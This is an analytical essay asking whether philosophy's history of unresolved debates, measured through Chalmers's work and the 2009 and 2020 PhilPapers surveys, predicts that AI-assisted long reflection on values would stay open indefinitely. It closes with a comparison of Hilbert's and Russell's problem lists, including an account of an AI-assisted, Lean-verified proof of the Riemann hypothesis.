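# Philosophy's record of settling questions and what it predicts for AI-assisted moral reflection

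## The argument from philosophy's record to endless moral reflection

Moral philosophy is the study of what makes actions right, outcomes good and lives worth living. Philosophers have argued for centuries, and in some cases for more than two thousand years, about central questions such as whether an act's consequences alone make it right and what a good life consists in, and they still disagree. Some plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leave questions of value for people to settle later, with help from AI systems. A critic of such plans can point to philosophy's record and predict that people will never settle these questions.

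### Deferred reflection

Under all these plans, AI systems do what people intend, and people take as long as they need to decide what is worth intending. *Deferred reflection* means leaving questions of value open now so that people can settle them later, after more thought and with AI help. Its main attraction is protection against error. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that every generation has had people who felt sure what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants found them obviously wrong. Anyone who fixed the values of a very powerful AI system today would risk the same mistake, with less chance of undoing it.

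The best-known version is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. In the strategy Ord sets out in *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the online commentary *What is existential security*, humanity first brings the risks that could destroy its long-term potential down to a lasting low level, then carries out the long reflection, and then sets about achieving that potential. In passages reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says the long reflection aims for a final answer about which future is best. That might be the true answer, if truth applies to moral questions, or else the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. He also allows that reason may be unable to resolve some disputes, in which case people should look for "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives".

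Ord guesses that the process would be worth spending centuries or more on. MacAskill suggested ten billion people debating for 10,000 years in one interview and a period of a million years in another. He would have AI systems do moral philosophy and present arguments to people, who would judge what is right and wrong themselves, at least at first. He now treats the long reflection as one proposal for a broader idea, "viatopia", his term for a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be.

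### The argument in four steps

The case against expecting such a process to finish runs as follows.

1. Able people have worked on the big moral questions for centuries.
2. Those questions have not closed.
3. AI-assisted reflection is the same activity, only faster.
4. So AI-assisted reflection on those questions will stay open indefinitely.

A question is *settled*, or closed, when nearly all competent inquirers accept one answer and no longer treat the question as open, though their agreement does not by itself make the answer true. Someone who reasons in these four steps takes an *outside view*, forecasting a case from how similar cases turned out and setting aside the details of the case itself. Such a forecast is only as good as its *reference class*, the set of similar cases it is based on. Wei Dai in 2013 and Daniel Kaufman in 2026 both drew conclusions about AI from philosophy's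 record, but the four steps can be assessed separately from either writer's version.

Even the premise about centuries of work is open to doubt, because a long period of time doesn't necessarily include much work. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill judge that people have so far done very little moral reflection. They expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought, which would make the whole history of ethics a small sample by comparison.

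Moorhouse and MacAskill see a danger in a small sample, although it might seem to favour deferred reflection by leaving room for progress that nobody has yet had the chance to make. They point out that two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but this is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. On their view, present moral agreement may exist only because nobody has reflected for very long. If reflection were a purely random walk, the typical distance between two reflectors would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them about ten times as far apart. The analogy assumes, however, that nothing draws the walkers toward a common point, and the two sides disagree about whether good reasoning does that.

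### Measuring whether questions close

The premise that philosophy's questions have not been settled needs a measure, and the most careful one is in David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, separates three questions. He first asks whether there is progress in philosophy, and thinks the answer is obviously yes. He then asks whether there is as much progress as in science, which he calls the Comparison Question, and answers no. The third, the Explanation Question, is why there is not more. The paper is mostly about the last two.

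Chalmers compares philosophy with the hard sciences, meaning at least mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He measures *collective convergence*, the increase over a period in how far a community agrees on the answer that is dominant at the end. Convergence is "large" when it matches what the hard sciences achieved on their own big questions over the same period. A field's *big questions* at a given time are those its members would then list as central. Chalmers uses the questions that were big at the start of the period because disagreement is part of what makes a question big, so a list of current big questions would show low agreement in any field.

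For the degree of agreement he suggests a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is how often pairs of respondents disagree and D_e is how often they would disagree by chance. Full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Counting pairs has a consequence that raw majorities hide. In a large community divided 50–50 between two answers, half of all pairs disagree. At 70–30 the share is still 42 percent, and at 90–10 it falls to 18 percent. A field that moves from an even split to a clear majority has therefore converged much less than one that moves from a clear majority to near-unanimity.

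Chalmers's main claim is that philosophers, as a community, have converged on true answers to their big questions far less than hard scientists have on theirs. He first argues that philosophers have converged little on any answers, citing among other evidence a 2009 survey of philosophers in which only one of thirty questions produced a view with over 80 percent support. He then infers that they have not converged much on the truth. This inference would fail if scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers converged weakly on truths, which he considers unlikely.

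In *Freedom to break the laws* (2004), Peter van Inwagen called disagreement in philosophy "pervasive and irresoluble". He wrote that if most philosophers affirm any thesis at all, it is a *negative thesis*, a claim that some theory is false, such as the claim that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. A negative thesis leaves open which theory is true. He granted that there is similar disagreement at the frontier of particle physics, but physicists have a large body of uncontroversial theory behind that frontier, and he saw almost nothing like it in philosophy. "Pervasive" describes philosophy's record, but "irresoluble" is a forecast and needs much more support.

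Some philosophers think the measure itself makes the record look worse than it is. Daniel Stoljar, as Coliva and Doulas report in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement* (2024), distinguishes a topic from the questions people ask within it, so a topic can last while philosophers settle one question after another. René Descartes in the seventeenth century and Frank Jackson in the twentieth both wrote about the relation of mind and body, but on Stoljar's account they asked different questions, and philosophers have answered Descartes's. Coliva and Doulas are not fully persuaded. They doubt that philosophers have converged on rejecting Descartes's assumption that matter is simply extension, and they add that if physics refuted it, philosophy cannot easily take the credit.

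Whether philosophers or scientists get credit for settling a question matters less for deferred reflection than for the reputation of philosophy departments. People who reflect with AI help may use any method they like, so a question that closed because scientists found the relevant facts still belongs in the reference class. A related worry is the *selection effect*, which distorts the record if questions stop counting as philosophy once somebody answers them. Chalmers mentions the question of whether all people are equal as one that may have reached consensus and dropped off the list. His thesis is comparative, so he can admit several such cases without giving it up. They do more damage to the four-step argument, because its second premise is that the moral questions have stayed open, and each one that closed weakens the forecast for the rest.

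### Agreement, truth and knowledge

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse for judging a plan meant to get values right. Reflection could lead to agreement on the truth, agreement on an error, some people knowing the answer without general agreement, or a lasting split that nobody can resolve.

If philosophers came to agree on an error, the agreement would look like success to them. Chalmers thinks philosophers have moved toward atheism over the past two centuries and, to a smaller extent, toward physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, but he notes that theists and dualists will count these shifts as regress. In *The 'P' Word* (2016), Raymond Tallis says that most philosophers accept physicalism, which he believes is probably wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same caution to morality. Modern people approve of how values have changed, but those changes shaped the people now judging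 them, so their approval is weak evidence of progress.

Individuals can also be right while the community stays divided. Chalmers says that no number of peers who denied the existence of consciousness would undermine his knowledge that he is conscious. Philosophers dispute how far this extends. Coliva and Doulas describe two views of disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally informed, intelligent and unbiased. On the conciliatory view, each should suspend belief or at least become less confident. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that one of the two reasoned correctly and may keep the belief. Even if the steadfast view is correct, individual knowledge does not give a society collective knowledge, Chalmers argues, except in special circumstances such as when the community defers to the individuals who know. So an AI system might hold a correct moral view and have good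 reasons for it, and the question would still be open among people unless they followed the reasons or deferred to the system.

The four-step argument predicts a lasting split, and Ord's plan already has a fallback for it, since conciliation does not need agreement on which view is true. Agreement on an error is harder to plan for because nobody would notice it. If there are no moral truths, there is no difference between agreeing on the truth and agreeing on an error, and the only questions left are whether people agree and whether they are content with what they agree on.

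### Whether AI would add only speed

Defenders of deferred reflection can reject the premise that AI-assisted reflection is the same activity done faster. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Nick Bostrom, who speculated in *Superintelligence* that the human brain may be unsuited to philosophy, and compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, philosophy's record reflects the limits of the inquirers at least as much as the nature of the questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill also name two kinds of disagreement that AI could plausibly reduce. Many moral disputes rest on disputes about facts. For example, two people may differ over legalising euthanasia because they expect different social consequences. Other disputes come from errors of reasoning that the person would admit once somebody pointed them out.

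They still do not expect widespread convergence, for reasons that depend little on philosophy's record. People would begin from different values and choose different ways of reflecting, and they might choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians now do with human ones. Present agreement on health, wealth and autonomy may also be misleading, because these goods serve almost any aim. Once technology has made them abundant, people who want the most pleasure and people who want to satisfy the most preferences would begin to favor different outcomes.

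The next step of the argument depends on whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If such facts exist (moral realism), people may well converge in belief, but the truth is likely to seem alien to them, and they may decline to act on it or avoid learning it. If no such facts exist (anti-realism), Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for different people to reach exactly the same view. Even two utilitarians, who both want to maximise happiness, would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it and which physical structures produce it most efficiently.

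This pessimism comes partly from a demanding target. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would converge on an accurate view *and* act on it, and they hold that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. A society could settle many moral questions in the sense that matters here and still miss that target. But their reasoning shows that refuting the "only faster" premise would not be enough to justify optimism. Even much better reasoners could disagree lastingly if they began from different starting points and no fact decided between those starting points.

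### Open for a long time, or unanswerable

The last step takes "open for centuries" to imply "open indefinitely". But some questions were open for a very long time before they closed, so the length of a dispute cannot by itself identify the unanswerable ones. A toy calculation shows roughly how much the length does prove. Suppose inquirers have a constant one-in-ten chance of settling a question in any century. The chance that it is still open after five centuries is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Someone who began evenly divided between this hypothesis and "it will never close" should then put about 63 percent on "never", rising to about 89 percent after twenty open centuries. But if the chance per century is one in a hundred, even twenty open centuries raise the estimate only to about 55 percent. A long record is therefore good evidence against quick closure but does little to distinguish slow closure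 from none, and a reflection lasting thousands of years would need only slow closure.

Van Inwagen's argument does not depend on duration. As *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017) summarises his criterion, a philosophical argument succeeds if it can convert any ideally rational agnostic to its conclusion. He infers from the way philosophers disagree that no argument for a substantive conclusion meets this test. Chalmers objects that actual philosophers are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show what ideal reasoners would do. This objection bears directly on deferred reflection, since AI help is supposed to improve reasoning.

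Van Inwagen also argues that humans are probably not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. He thinks the lack of progress makes it unlikely that we are far above the necessary level, and that it would be a coincidence if we were just barely at it. Chalmers doubts that this would be a coincidence, because humans seem to be just barely at the level needed for science and mathematics, and philosophy may or may not fall in the same range. He adds that even if van Inwagen is right, people could build artificial beings more intelligent than themselves, which could build others more intelligent still, and these might answer the questions. So a critic who explains the record by human limits has given a reason to expect AI-assisted reflection to go differently. The critic can only reply that people may not understand answers found by minds far above theirs, a problem Moorhouse and MacAskill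 compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

Chalmers lists four reasons why inquirers might fail to converge: there is no truth to find, they are using words differently, they lack relevant facts, or they reason imperfectly. He suspects that imperfect reasoning explains many of the hardest cases. A question is strictly unanswerable only when there is no truth to find, and he has some sympathy with that diagnosis in ethics. He leaves open whether humans can solve the big questions.

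How long the questions stay open also affects how burdensome deferred reflection would be. Ord would let people act before they finish reflecting, as long as they are confident enough about the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step. In a reply quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that ordinary local choices add up within decades to changes that nobody could reverse without unbearable sacrifice. He says that preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. If the questions never close, people would have to keep up that coordination permanently or fall back on Ord's conciliation while the disputes continued.

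## The 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys of philosophers' views

Van Inwagen's claim that philosophical disagreement is pervasive was an informed impression, and until 2009 few people writing on the subject had better evidence. That year, Chalmers and fellow philosopher David Bourget surveyed professional philosophers on thirty well-known questions through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. They ran a larger survey in 2020. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, *David Chalmers argument junkie*, Chalmers said the first survey had to some extent formalised the common observation that philosophers disagree a lot.

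*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) describes a companion survey in which philosophers predicted the results of the main survey. According to PhilPapers, 727 people took part. Individual predictions were usually far from the actual results, and the community as a whole substantially overestimated or underestimated the popularity of several important positions.

### Who answered, and what they could answer

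The 2009 survey targeted all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, 62 of which were in the United States. Most of the departments came from a ranking of doctoral programmes in English-speaking countries, and the organisers added ten others that were comparably strong in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. The survey was completed by 931 people (47.2 percent). In a note, *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, the organisers judged this rate high enough to allow reasonable inferences about the whole group.

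The 2020 survey targeted a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers, made up of regular faculty in six mainly English-speaking countries and English-publishing philosophers elsewhere. Of these, 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. The organisers kept the original thirty questions, added ten more for everyone, and put each of sixty further questions to a random sixth of the respondents. Respondents could choose to answer the rest, and 925 answered all hundred.

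Both surveys were multiple choice, with brief labels such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it. They could also reject all the options, choose another alternative, say they were undecided, or say that the question was too unclear or had no factual answer. The published percentages usually combine "accept" and "lean toward", so a philosopher who barely prefers physicalism counts the same as one who is certain of it. Even when a large majority favors one answer, many of them may still regard the question as open.

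Philosophers who answered the surveys may differ from those who didn't. In 2009 the organisers could check only a few characteristics, such as gender and region, and correcting for those changed no main answer by as much as one percentage point. The 2020 sample was less balanced, with specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the study of knowledge) about one and a half times as common among respondents as in the target group. After the organisers reweighted the answers by gender and specialisation, few results moved by more than three points, but some of the apparent consensus shrank. For example, support for the view that true contradictions are impossible fell from 54 to 45 percent. Reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, and philosophers who think the questions are badly posed may be especially likely to ignore the invitation.

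A philosopher writing in the essay magazine The Point pressed this last worry, arguing that the format treats philosophy as a set of clear questions with two or three possible answers, whereas some of the most valuable work challenges the questions. Ludwig Wittgenstein, for example, argued that certain disputes between rival "isms" collapse when examined closely, and it is hard to imagine him picking an option. The organisers had acknowledged that some respondents felt alienated by the questions, but the critic thought better questions would not help, because the problem was with asking questions in this way. If the critic is right, the surveys could miss progress that consists in philosophers learning to stop asking a question.

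### How much philosophers agreed in 2020

The table shows twelve of the 2020 results, with the brief labels spelled out. Where many respondents endorsed several answers, the figures include only those who endorsed one. The capital punishment question is one of the sixty additional questions, so its respondents include volunteers.

| Question | Accept or lean toward (percent) | Chance that two respondents match |
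|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes (non-skeptical realism) 79.5; idealism 6.6; skepticism 5.4 | 0.64 |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75.1; yes 17.7 | 0.60 |
| Is there knowledge that does not depend on experience? | Yes 72.8; no 18.5 | 0.56 |
| Does science describe a reality independent of us? | Scientific realism 72.4; anti-realism 15.0 | 0.55 |
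| Is there a God? | Atheism 66.9; theism 18.9 | 0.48 |
| Are there moral facts? | Moral realism 62.1; anti-realism 26.1 | 0.45 |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and determinism would not rule it out (compatibilism) 59.2; yes, but determinism would (libertarianism) 18.8; no 11.2 | 0.40 |
| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 51.9; non-physicalism 32.1 | 0.37 |
| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No (nominalism) 41.9; yes (Platonism) 38.4 | 0.32 |
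| Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when a reliable predictor has foreseen the choice | Take two boxes 39.0; take one box 31.2 | 0.25 |
| Which political philosophy is right? | Egalitarianism 38.3; communitarianism 22.1; libertarianism 10.3 | 0.21 |
| Which general theory of right action is correct? | Virtue ethics 25.0; consequentialism 21.4; deontology 19.7 | 0.15 |

The last column is a simple measure of agreement. If the listed answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same one is

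M = p₁² + p₂² + …

The chance that two randomly chosen respondents favor the same listed view is 0.795² + 0.066² + 0.054² ≈ 0.64 for the external world and 0.250² + 0.214² + 0.197² ≈ 0.15 for the theory of right action. "Other" answers never count as a match, because two people who reject the listed options may do so for opposite reasons.

This rule makes disagreement look somewhat greater than it is. About 15 percent of respondents endorsed a combination of the three moral theories, and two people who accept the same combination do agree. But even if everyone outside the three single answers held one identical view, the figure for moral theory would rise only to 0.26. Dropping those people gives 0.34, almost exactly the one-in-three chance of agreement if everyone picked one of the three theories at random. The same adjustment raises the figure for the external world to 0.76.

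None of the twelve questions is settled. Even on whether there is a knowable external world, about one in three pairs of respondents gave answers that don't match. The most widely accepted answer in the survey, at 95.1 percent, was that at least some adult humans are conscious.

Respondents agreed far more on some moral judgments about particular acts or practices than on general moral theories. Three quarters rejected capital punishment, and 81.7 percent thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances. This is encouraging for deferred reflection, since many practical decisions require such a judgment but not a theory. However, philosophers are also politically unusual (they preferred socialism to capitalism by nearly two to one), and some of their agreement on these judgments may come from that shared outlook.

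### What changed between 2009 and 2020

To compare the two surveys fairly, the organisers restricted the 2020 figures to 100 departments similar to those of 2009 and counted only people who endorsed a single answer. In those departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers responded. The organisers then calculated each answer's *swing*, which is the change in its relative strength between the surveys. An answer's relative strength is its share minus the average share of all the listed answers to that question.

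| Answer | 2009 (percent) | 2020 (percent) | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard for "knowing" something is the same in every context (invariantism) | 31.1 | 21.0 | −7.5 |
| Non-classical logic | 15.4 | 17.0 | +6.7 |
| The standard for "knowing" something shifts with context (contextualism) | 40.1 | 42.4 | +5.1 |
| A person can sincerely judge an act right without any motivation to do it | 29.8 | 33.2 | +4.4 |
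| Some knowledge does not depend on experience | 71.1 | 74.8 | +4.3 |
| Laws of nature merely summarise regularities (Humeanism) | 24.7 | 24.4 | +4.3 |
| Compatibilism about free will | 59.1 | 62.8 | +3.5 |
| Truth is correspondence with the facts | 50.8 | 44.4 | −3.4 |

Non-classical logic and Humeanism about laws have large positive swings mainly because their rivals lost support, mostly to "other". Non-classical logic gained under two percentage points, and Humeanism lost a fraction of a point. Support for classical logic dropped from 51.6 to 39.8 percent, while "other" answers to that question rose from 33.0 to 43.2 percent. Some of this shift is probably due to the survey's format, because the 2020 version made it easier to endorse more than one answer and the comparison counts people who did so as "other".

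Some shifts were toward the answer that already led, as with compatibilism, and others were toward a minority view. On two questions the most popular answer changed. More philosophers now think that aesthetic value is subjective than think it is objective, and more now think that a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it than think this is impossible.

The chance that two respondents match is a more direct test of whether philosophers moved toward agreement. The published comparison covers 29 of the original questions. Between 2009 and 2020 this chance rose on 11 of them and fell on 18, and the average fell from 0.32 to 0.31. The largest fall was on logic, from 0.29 to 0.19, and the largest rise was on knowledge without experience, from 0.54 to 0.58. If "other" answers are left out to remove the effect of the new form, agreement rose on 15 questions and fell on 14,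 sometimes by negligible amounts. That is about what one would expect if there were no trend.

Chance could also explain many of the individual changes. With samples of this size, a share near 50 percent can easily differ by four or five points between two surveys even if no opinions have changed. The rise in moral realism from 56.4 to 59.9 percent falls within that range, as do most of the changes on the big traditional questions. The fall in support for invariantism is too large to dismiss as chance.

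Among philosophers who answered both surveys, swings were under two points on most questions. The organisers took this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. Much of the change in departments came from younger philosophers who had not taken part in 2009. For example, the share who believe in knowledge without experience rose in the departments but fell slightly, from 73.9 to 71.5 percent, among the people who answered twice. Plans that expect people to reach agreement through reflection depend on arguments persuading people who already hold a view. Departments changed partly by hiring in this period, so the change in their views is little evidence of whether arguments do this.

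### Specialists and non-specialists

If sustained work on a question led people to the answer, specialists should agree with each other more than their colleagues do. Bourget and Chalmers compared the two groups' answers in the 2009 survey, leaving out "other" answers, and found an average gap of 9.31 percentage points. Specialists also rejected the choice they were given more often, 15.4 percent of the time compared with 12.2 percent for everyone else. Nearly 39 percent of specialists rejected the choice between empiricism and rationalism, a dispute over whether knowledge comes mainly from experience or from reason. These figures lend some support to the critic in The Point, since the people who know a question best are more inclined than others to say it is the wrong question.

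In the 2020 survey, specialists did not consistently agree with one another more than other philosophers did. Among respondents who chose a listed answer, 77 percent of decision theorists would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, against 54 percent of other philosophers. Three quarters of specialists in aesthetics think aesthetic value is objective, while others are almost evenly split. But logicians are more divided than non-logicians over classical logic, which 54 percent of logicians favour, compared with 73 percent of non-logicians. Epistemologists are also more divided than their colleagues over whether the standard for knowledge shifts with context. Among specialists in normative ethics, the study of general theories of right action, 49 percent chose deontology (on which some acts are wrong whatever their results), against 37 percent of others.

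The widest gap between specialists and other philosophers is in the philosophy of religion, where 78 percent of specialists and 17 percent of others are theists. Studying the arguments may lead people to theism, or religious people may be more likely to take up the subject. The organisers said their data could not show which way the influence runs. The same uncertainty applies to every specialist group, so neither the decision theorists' agreement nor the logicians' division is good evidence of how longer reflection would change the views of a representative group of people.

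### What philosophers think of progress

Most philosophers think their field makes at least some progress despite their disagreements. In the 2020 survey, 41.7 percent said there is a lot of philosophical progress, 46.6 percent said a little and 3.8 percent said none. On a separate question, 56.2 percent said there is a lot of philosophical knowledge.

Respondents may be counting other achievements as progress, such as clearer distinctions or the refutation of bad arguments. They may also believe that some philosophers have found the right answers, even though others disagree. Dellsen, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, distinguish making progress from being able to recognize it. Widespread disagreement could prevent philosophers from identifying their successes even if they have had some. However, progress that nobody can identify is of limited use for deferred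 reflection, because people need to know which answer to act on.

The answers about philosophy's aim also complicate the use of agreement as a measure of its success. Respondents could choose several aims, and 55.8 percent chose understanding, 42.2 percent truth or knowledge, 31.2 percent wisdom, 22.7 percent goodness or justice and 12.6 percent happiness. Only 17.7 percent chose truth or knowledge alone. People can understand a dispute thoroughly, including how the parts of each position fit together and what accepting it means giving up, without resolving it.

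### Helton's argument that agreement would be a defect

The philosopher Grace Helton (2024) goes further in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* and denies that philosophers should hope to agree. She asks readers to imagine two communities of philosophers, each with thousands of members at any time and a history of centuries or even millennia. In the first, nearly everyone agrees on the core questions. For example, they might all hold that morality is wholly a matter of optimising pleasure, and argue only about which version of that theory to adopt. In the second, philosophers never reach a stable answer, and each generation overturns the assumptions of the last. Helton thinks something is philosophically wrong with the first community, though she leaves open what, and that the second might be ideal.

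Helton considers several ways to explain this reaction away. People may prefer what is familiar, but many philosophers are embarrassed by their profession's disagreements and long for something different. Readers may suspect that the first community enforces its doctrines, but her reaction persists when she stipulates that its members think freely. It also persists when she supposes that compelling arguments led them to agree, although she accepts that a small or short-lived school could agree in this way without any defect. She answers the objection that good reasoners would be bound to converge by citing Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who argue that people who start from different beliefs can apply respected methods perfectly and still disagree. One such method is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

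One could reply that the first community is ideal and that our imagination is at fault. Helton thinks this reply leads to a very unappealing view. If we cannot imagine even roughly how much more sophisticated versions of our methods could bring a large community to well-founded agreement, our methods are probably the wrong ones altogether. She calls this view *philosophical primitivism* and compares it to living before science. To avoid it, she tentatively accepts that lasting agreement on the core questions would be a defect, at least in some areas of philosophy.

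Deferred reflection has two good defenses. Helton limits her thesis to some areas, and she grants that many people in applied ethics do want others to agree with them. Plans for advanced AI need answers to practical questions of this kind, such as which beings deserve moral consideration and what people should do with great wealth. A debate about these questions can be fascinating and still leave the beings concerned badly treated. Chalmers's position, that much of philosophy aims at truth, is easier to defend here than for philosophy in general, because people act even when they haven't resolved how they should.

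The other reply is to accept primitivism. Helton wants to avoid this conclusion, but anyone who thinks human brains are poorly suited to philosophy already believes something close to it, and may expect AI systems to find better methods. This reply has a problem too, because if our present methods are hopeless, we have no established way to check the methods an AI system proposes to replace them. Helton's argument therefore does not show that agreement about values would be bad, but her dilemma is a problem for anyone who expects agreement to come from doing more of what philosophers do now.

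### From eleven years to centuries

The surveys measure current opinion fairly well, at least among analytic philosophers, but they are much weaker evidence of where opinion is heading. Moral realism gained 3.5 points in the comparable departments between 2009 and 2020, and at that pace it would reach 95 percent in about 110 years. But the gain is small enough to be chance, so the same two figures are also consistent with opinion never shifting. The surveys are evidence against philosophers settling questions quickly, since no question went from disputed to settled in those eleven years and the average level of agreement did not rise.

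Respondents' ages give some evidence about opinion slightly further back than the surveys themselves. Philosophers seldom change their answers, so older respondents partly preserve the opinions the profession held when they were young. If the profession had been converging quickly for several decades, older and younger respondents should differ a good deal. In 2020 the strongest correlation between year of birth and any answer was only 0.27, for veganism, so age accounts for about 7 percent of the variation on that question. None of the three general moral theories is among the answers most strongly correlated with age, which suggests that opinion on them has been fairly stable for decades, although the sample is missing philosophers who retired or left the profession.

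The choice of questions also limits the surveys. The organisers looked for widely discussed topics, so a question that philosophers had already closed had little chance of appearing. Because of this same selection effect, the surveys cannot show what proportion of past questions closed. Some of the survey questions are old enough for the comparison Chalmers makes in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, since philosophers were already debating God, free will and the mind centuries ago. The leading answers on these three topics had between 52 and 67 percent support in 2020. Finding the rate of closure requires starting from an old list of questions and following each one forward.

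The surveys also cannot isolate the effect of doing more philosophy, which is the effect that matters if AI adds only speed. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points to long-term growth in professional philosophers' output without convergence on the big questions. This is the closest thing to a historical test of whether more of the same activity settles those questions, and the result is discouraging. But much of the additional output concerns narrow questions, and more papers from people with similar abilities and methods may be a poor model of reflection with much more capable assistants.

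A third survey of comparable departments would help separate slow trends from chance, but there appears to be none so far. PhilPapers' *2009 and 2020 articles* lists papers on only these two surveys, and on its page about the 2009 survey PhilPapers describes the 2020 one as its most recent.

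## Hilbert's mathematical problems and Russell's philosophical problems a century on

To track old questions over time, Chalmers would like to have PhilPapers surveys from 1809 and 1909, with matching surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Nobody ran any, so *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* compares two lists of problems instead. The German mathematician David Hilbert published 23 unsolved problems in 1900, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, a short introduction to the subject, in 1912. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems, with universal agreement on the answers, and have partly solved seven more. None of Russell's problems has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close.

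### What it took to close the Riemann hypothesis

Chalmers's count dates from 2014, when the most famous item on Hilbert's list was still open. The Riemann hypothesis, part of Hilbert's eighth problem, is a claim with consequences for how prime numbers spread along the number line. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. He conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only where s has real part 1/2.

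Mathematicians knew what an answer to the Riemann hypothesis would look like. They had proved many theorems that depend on its being true, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, David Loeffler and Michael Stoll (2025) stated the hypothesis in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Their version went into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the exact wording was public more than a year before the proof appeared.

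On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search for about six weeks while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported that he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no full proof that people could read.

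Volunteers first had to check that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's kernel, a small program that applies basic logical axioms and looks for gaps, checked the steps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Several checkers accepted the proof, and the verifiers found no extra unproven assumptions in it. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in the proof. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups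 confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A question that had been open for 167 years therefore came very close to being settled within a day. Some formalities remain. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution, and in December it had not decided whether to do so. Hilbert's eighth problem also covers other questions, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so the Riemann proof alone does not settle it.

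### Russell's question about the table

Russell began by asking whether any knowledge is so certain that no reasonable person could doubt it, and he took a table as his example. The table's colour and shape seem to change as an observer moves around it. He concluded that people are immediately aware of "sense-data", such as patches of colour, rather than the table itself, and he asked whether there is a real table behind them. He admitted that nobody can strictly prove that life is not a dream, but he thought that physical objects are the simplest explanation of our experience. For example, it is easier to understand why a cat grows hungry between meals if the cat exists when nobody is looking at it.

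Philosophers' views on this question have shifted somewhat since 1912. Most now accept that there is a knowable external world. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, only 4 percent chose idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, which Russell spent a chapter opposing. Philosophers have also largely abandoned Russell's own starting point, the sense-datum theory of perception, which just 3 percent chose. Chalmers suggests that this may be one of the rare cases in which many arguments together established a negative thesis.

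Philosophers rejected sense-data without agreeing on an alternative. In the same survey, 32 percent held that experience represents the world as being a certain way, 12 and 11 percent backed two other theories, and 42 percent gave some other answer. Philosophers also remain divided over how anyone knows that the table is there, which Chalmers regards as arguably the bigger question. Part of that dispute is whether whatever justifies a belief must lie within the believer's perspective. On this question, 43 percent said no, 26 percent said yes, and the rest gave other answers. Over a century, philosophers have abandoned some of the answers available to Russell and made the others more elaborate.

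### Whether the two lists are comparable

Hilbert chose problems that he wanted professional mathematicians to attack, and his fame ensured that many did. Russell was writing for beginners, and many of his questions had already defeated philosophers for centuries, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had been open for only 41 years when Hilbert listed it. Questions that have survived for centuries are likely to be hard, so Russell's list would probably have done worse than Hilbert's even if philosophers were as good as mathematicians at settling new questions. However, Russell's selection also seems biased towards tractable problems, since he says in his preface that he mostly kept to those on which he could offer something positive and constructive.

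Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* is mainly about knowledge and has no chapter on ethics. The comparison with Hilbert's problems is therefore only indirect evidence about moral questions, and it depends on whether those questions resemble ones about tables and perception.

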